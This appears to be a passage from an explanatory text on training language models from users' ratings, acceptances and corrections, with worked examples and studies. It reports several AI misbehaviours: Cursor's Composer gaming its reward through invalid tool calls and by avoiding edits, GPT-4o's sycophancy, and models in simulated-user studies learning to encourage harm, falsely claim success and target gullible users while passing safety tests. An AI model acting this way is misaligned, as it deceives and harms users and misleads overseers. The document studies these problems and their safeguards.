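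But users react in order to get something done, not to teach, so their reactions can be misleading. The model's answers can also influence the people whose approval it learns from.

### What users' reactions can mean

Some signals are explicit judgements from users, such as ratings. Others are implicit, meaning the developer infers a judgement from something the user did for another reason.

| What the user does | What it suggests | What else it could mean |
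|---|---|---|
| Clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The answer was good or bad | The answer was welcome or unwelcome, whether or not it was true |
| Accepts or ignores a suggestion | It was or wasn't what she wanted | She accepted it as a starting point, or never read it |
| Keeps the model's edit | The edit works | Nobody has looked at it since |
| Writes a correction | The last answer failed in the way she describes | She changed her mind, or is wrong herself |

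Ratings, acceptances and lasting edits set at least part of the objective whenever a program turns them into reward, because different reactions would change which policy is best. A correction can help set the objective or only help the model meet it. Suppose a user writes that the model's code crashes on empty files. If the developer rewards only code that passes a fixed set of tests, her message just helps the model find such code, as other written critiques do. But she helps define what counts as a good answer if the developer trains the model towards whatever answer her message calls for.

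### Suggestions that users accept or ignore

The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab that predicts a programmer's next change, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) is the company's account of how it trains this model on users' responses. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user has a 40% chance of accepting a suggestion, showing it earns 0.75 × 0.4 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 on average. At a 10% chance, it earns −0.15, so showing nothing is better. The break-even point is 25%. If the rewards for acceptance and rejection were 0.5 and −0.5, it would be 50%. The model therefore learns from users which suggestions succeed, but Cursor sets the penalty for an unwanted interruption. The real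 reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and whether the model can suggest more changes elsewhere in the code.

Cursor uses a policy-gradient method, which needs suggestions from the current version of the model. After each update, the company therefore has to give the new version to users and collect their responses before it can calculate the next update. This takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

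The company claims that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 of 79. The gain would then be mostly fewer interruptions. The training rewarded acceptance, so the figures don't show whether the accepted code was any better.

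### A coding agent with a new version every five hours

Cursor uses a similar approach for Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post from March 2026, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from their sessions.
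2. A program converts users' responses into rewards.
3. Training adjusts the model to earn more of this reward.
4. The company runs the new version on its own tests, to check that it hasn't become noticeably worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, users get the new version.

Cursor reports that, in a comparison between versions, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

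Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call carries no penalty. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor started counting them as failures. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward again.

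Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in real use than in a simulation, because users who need working code will object. This is plausible for missing edits, which a programmer soon notices, but less so for flattery or hidden errors, because the user may be pleased with the response at the time.

### Learning from corrections

Developers can learn more from a user's follow-up message than from a click. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of messages, users tried again with some feedback on the previous answer, while only 1.25% of messages expressed praise or satisfaction. In the button experiments, by contrast, people tended to praise more than they punished. A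 satisfied chatbot user can leave or ask something else without giving praise.

The Meta researchers used these conversations in two ways. In the first, a model rewrites its answer in light of the user's complaint, and DPO trains it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, the model writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model scores them using a summary of the user's preferences inferred from earlier conversations. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers form the training pair. Both methods change the objective, but in the second the user does not judge the answers.

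The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 model preferred the trained model's answer to ChatGPT's original one. The starting model was Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Fit to the user (%) | Following the request (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 30.6 | 32.5 |
| Rewrites without the user's feedback | 52.5 | 41.3 | 46.3 |
| Rewrites with the user's feedback | 54.6 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| Reward model without the user's history | 52.7 | 43.3 | 47.9 |
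| Reward model with the user's history | 61.0 | 46.8 | 51.3 |

Most of the improvement required no information from the user beyond the request. Rewriting with feedback added 19.5 points overall, and rewriting without it added 13.8. Ten human judges preferred the models trained with user information to the starting model in 73% and 74% of comparisons, but they didn't compare those models with the versions trained without that information.

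The training also wasn't live. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, Jin and colleagues replaced its answers with new ones from Llama. Users' complaints were therefore about the original answers, and may not always have applied to the replacements.

### Comparing the answer before and after a complaint

A method from 2026 needs neither a rewrite nor a reward model. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model can often tell what was wrong with its answer once it has read the user's reply. Their program runs the same model twice on the answer it has already given, once with the original conversation and once with the user's next message added. It then compares the probabilities of each token. If x is the conversation, o the user's next message and yᵢ the ith token of the answer, the token's advantage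 is

log [π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)]

Suppose a user asks a model for a yes or no answer, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that she wanted only one word. If her objection lowers the probability of the comma from 60% to 10%, the comma's advantage is log(0.1/0.6), or −1.79, so training makes the comma less likely. A token whose probability rises from 70% to 90% gets an advantage of 0.25. If the user moves on to an unrelated question, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing, so the program doesn't have to determine whether a change of subject means approval.

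Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 stored WildChat conversations, first from a set filtered for signs of feedback and then from a random sample.

| Test | Before | After filtered conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (open-ended requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
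| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small. A model half the size gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. When the researchers instead trained that smaller model to imitate the stored ChatGPT answers, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9, so the benefit came from users' reactions rather than from copying ChatGPT.

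The method also adapted a model to individual simulated users. After 50 exchanges with a user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. When the experimenters reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon reversed its style.

This training uses no other reward, so the model's interpretation of the user's message sets the objective. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that under idealized assumptions this amounts to maximizing the user's unstated reward. They also warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to teach the model something harmful.

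### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users can approve of an answer because it is good, but also because it agrees with them, hides a failure or changes what they believe. A rating doesn't show the reason for the approval, so a model trained on ratings may learn whichever way of getting approval is easiest.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

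OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes a model's sycophancy partly to user ratings. An update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

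Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.58. If ratings make up 50%, the candid answer scores 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70. Increasing the weight on ratings can therefore reverse which answer earns more reward, even if the developer never intended ratings to be the main objective.

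This explanation is credible but unproven. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and its post reports no test of removing only the ratings. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the problem more generally to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's automated evaluations before the release looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users was also positive, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up clicks used in training, so they share that signal's weakness. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the metrics look good.

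### Training on the approval of simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when approval is the whole objective. They trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from users played by other language models. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the highest- and lowest-rated ones, repeating this until ratings stopped rising.

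| Situation | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A therapy-like talk with someone tempted to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A booking that fails without the user seeing the error | Apparent success | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Someone unsure whether to try something harmful | Advice that led to a pleasant experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
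| Political questions | Agreement | To agree even with extreme views |

The model had already received safety training and seldom behaved like this at first, except in some of the advice conversations. But harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Not all users would reward encouragement of a harmful plan, so in a further experiment with the therapy conversations, only 2% did. Their descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users while giving appropriate advice to the rest, even when it wasn't told that they were gullible.

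To see why so small a share is enough, suppose 98 of 100 users give +1 for honest advice and −1 for encouragement, and the other two do the opposite. If the model can't tell the users apart, it does best by giving everyone honest advice, which earns 98 − 2 = 96, whereas encouraging everyone earns −96. But if it can recognise the two, it earns 100 by encouraging only them. Good feedback from the majority therefore doesn't protect a minority that the model can recognise.

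Such a model is also hard to detect. The model trained with a user population in which 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. These tests don't reproduce the situations that trigger its harmful behaviour.

The experiment had no real users, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that making harmful advice lead to pleasant experiences was unrealistic. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would in a commercial product.

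### A theory of influence over one's teacher

The problem extends beyond language models. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) analyse any agent that learns its objective while pursuing it. In their example, a child chooses between becoming a banker or a doctor, and adopts whichever goal a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor 1, so the child gains if the parent recommends banking.

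Whether the child can exploit this depends on what the parents would say.

| The parents' answers | What the child can influence | Name for the learning process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | Nothing | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | Which answer she gets, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The goal itself | Riggable |

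In an uninfluenceable process, facts that the agent can't change determine the goal, and its questions only reveal them. A process is riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the expected goal. More precisely, let π be the agent's policy, h a complete history of what it does and observes, and P(R | h) the probability that the process then settles on reward function R. The process is unriggable if the average

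Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R

is the same for every policy, including from any point partway through.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still give an agent a reason to manipulate its own goal. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. The process is unriggable because the chance that the agent ends up wanting white to win is 50% whether or not it swaps. But the agent will swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

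Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a grid of 12 squares, where each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They trained a standard agent, which adopted the answer of the first parent it asked, and a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked. They calculated the true reward from the mother's answer, which they took as correct.

| The parents' answers | True reward, standard agent | True reward, counterfactual agent |
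|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, but unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent learned not to ask. Until it asked, its reward gave each career half the weight, so going straight for the banker's money earned 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 under that reward. When the parents answered independently, it asked the father because he was closer, and often got the wrong answer.

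A user who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation is in the same position as the parents. Her standard may depend on what the chatbot has told her, so the training process is probably riggable. The grid agents learned their behaviour by trial and error, without intending to manipulate anyone. But they trained in a tiny world with known parents, so the experiment can't show how easily a language model would find a similar strategy. The evidence on that question comes from the simulated users.

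### Possible safeguards, and the evidence for them

Asking for the judgement later gives a user time to discover a failure. If the model falsely says that it has booked her flight, she might click thumbs-up if asked immediately but thumbs-down if asked at the airport. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Cursor's count of lasting edits also relies on a later judgement. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. Neither OpenAI's nor Cursor's account compares training on early feedback with training on late feedback.

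Collecting ratings later doesn't help if the model has changed what the user wants. In the advice experiment, users rated the model after acting on its advice, and it still learned to nudge them towards harm because they had enjoyed the result. The false booking claims, by contrast, were rewarded only because users couldn't see the error, so showing it to them should remove much of the reward for lying.

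A developer can also mix users' ratings with other training signals. OpenAI says that its primary reward had restrained sycophancy before the update, which suggests that mixing can work if the weights are right. But in the therapy experiment, harmful behaviour fell little even when up to 75% of the training data came from standard safety datasets. One likely reason is that general safety examples don't cover the conversations in which harmful behaviour earns high ratings. The model still scored better on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so the safeguard mostly made it look safer.

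Using a separate model to filter training conversations has had mixed results. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini review conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point scale, and also used the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk users out of travelling, which was harder to detect. In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the obvious cases, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

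Filtering was much more successful at Meta, where training on users' corrections improved the win rate by 23.4 points with a filter and only 2.5 points without one. But that filter was meant to remove poor feedback and poor rewrites, so its success is weak evidence that filtering would work against manipulation. An evaluator is likely to help most if it has information that the user lacks, such as whether the booking went through.

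The most direct safeguard is to let the model optimise only judgements that it couldn't have influenced. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions to an agent. If the agent must maximise the reward described in an envelope sealed an hour ago, it can't affect its goal. If someone will write the description in an hour, the agent can write it itself. If the goal is what someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, the agent again gains nothing by tampering with the envelope. A chatbot's developer could approximate this safeguard by using standards that the user wrote before the conversation, or ratings from people who took no part in it. Williams and colleagues note that a model usually knows nothing about a paid annotator, so it can't adapt its tricks to that person, though it can still learn tricks that work on most people.

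The counterfactual agent did at least as well as the standard one in all four grid tests, but this safeguard makes it harder to correct a goal later. Armstrong and colleagues concede that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The simulated user whose preferences reversed after 250 exchanges shows why developers may still want to allow such changes. But a model that adapts quickly when a user's preferences change can also get more reward by changing them itself. A compromise would be to let users adjust harmless matters such as length and tone, but to keep their approval out of the reward for medical or personal advice.

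### Who is heard

Users who react often can have far more influence than those who don't. Suppose a service has 1,000 users. Ten of them rate 100 answers each, 490 rate one each, and 500 never rate anything. Those ten, 1% of users, supply 67% of the ratings. If the developer counts at most five ratings per person, the ten users' share falls to about 9%. Cobot's designers dealt with the same problem by learning from each user separately.

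Jin and colleagues tested whether the number of people giving feedback matters. They trained one model on conversations with 1,268 users and another on a similar amount of data from only ten. The model trained with more users won more comparisons, which suggests that ten heavy users are a poor substitute for a varied group. But the researchers had kept only users with enough conversations and meaningful feedback, and they also tested the models on users who gave plenty of feedback. The result is therefore weak evidence about people who visit once or never complain.

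Filtering feedback can also exclude some users' views. Jin and colleagues count feedback that departs from common expectations as one kind of noise in their data. Some of it may be careless or malicious, but some may come from users with unusual needs. The filter partly allows for this by considering each user's apparent preferences.

Even if every user counted equally, a single model couldn't suit them all. Of 5,000 WildChat users, about 50% seemed to prefer long, informative answers and 36% concise ones. Training on the average would favour long answers and disappoint over a third of users. Personalization avoids this, but gives the model the information it needs to treat susceptible users differently. Personalization may be safer if people state their preferences openly, so that they can see and change what the model has recorded.

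None of these methods reaches the 500 users who never rate anything. To find out what they think, a developer has to ask a random sample of all users, including people who have stopped using the service.
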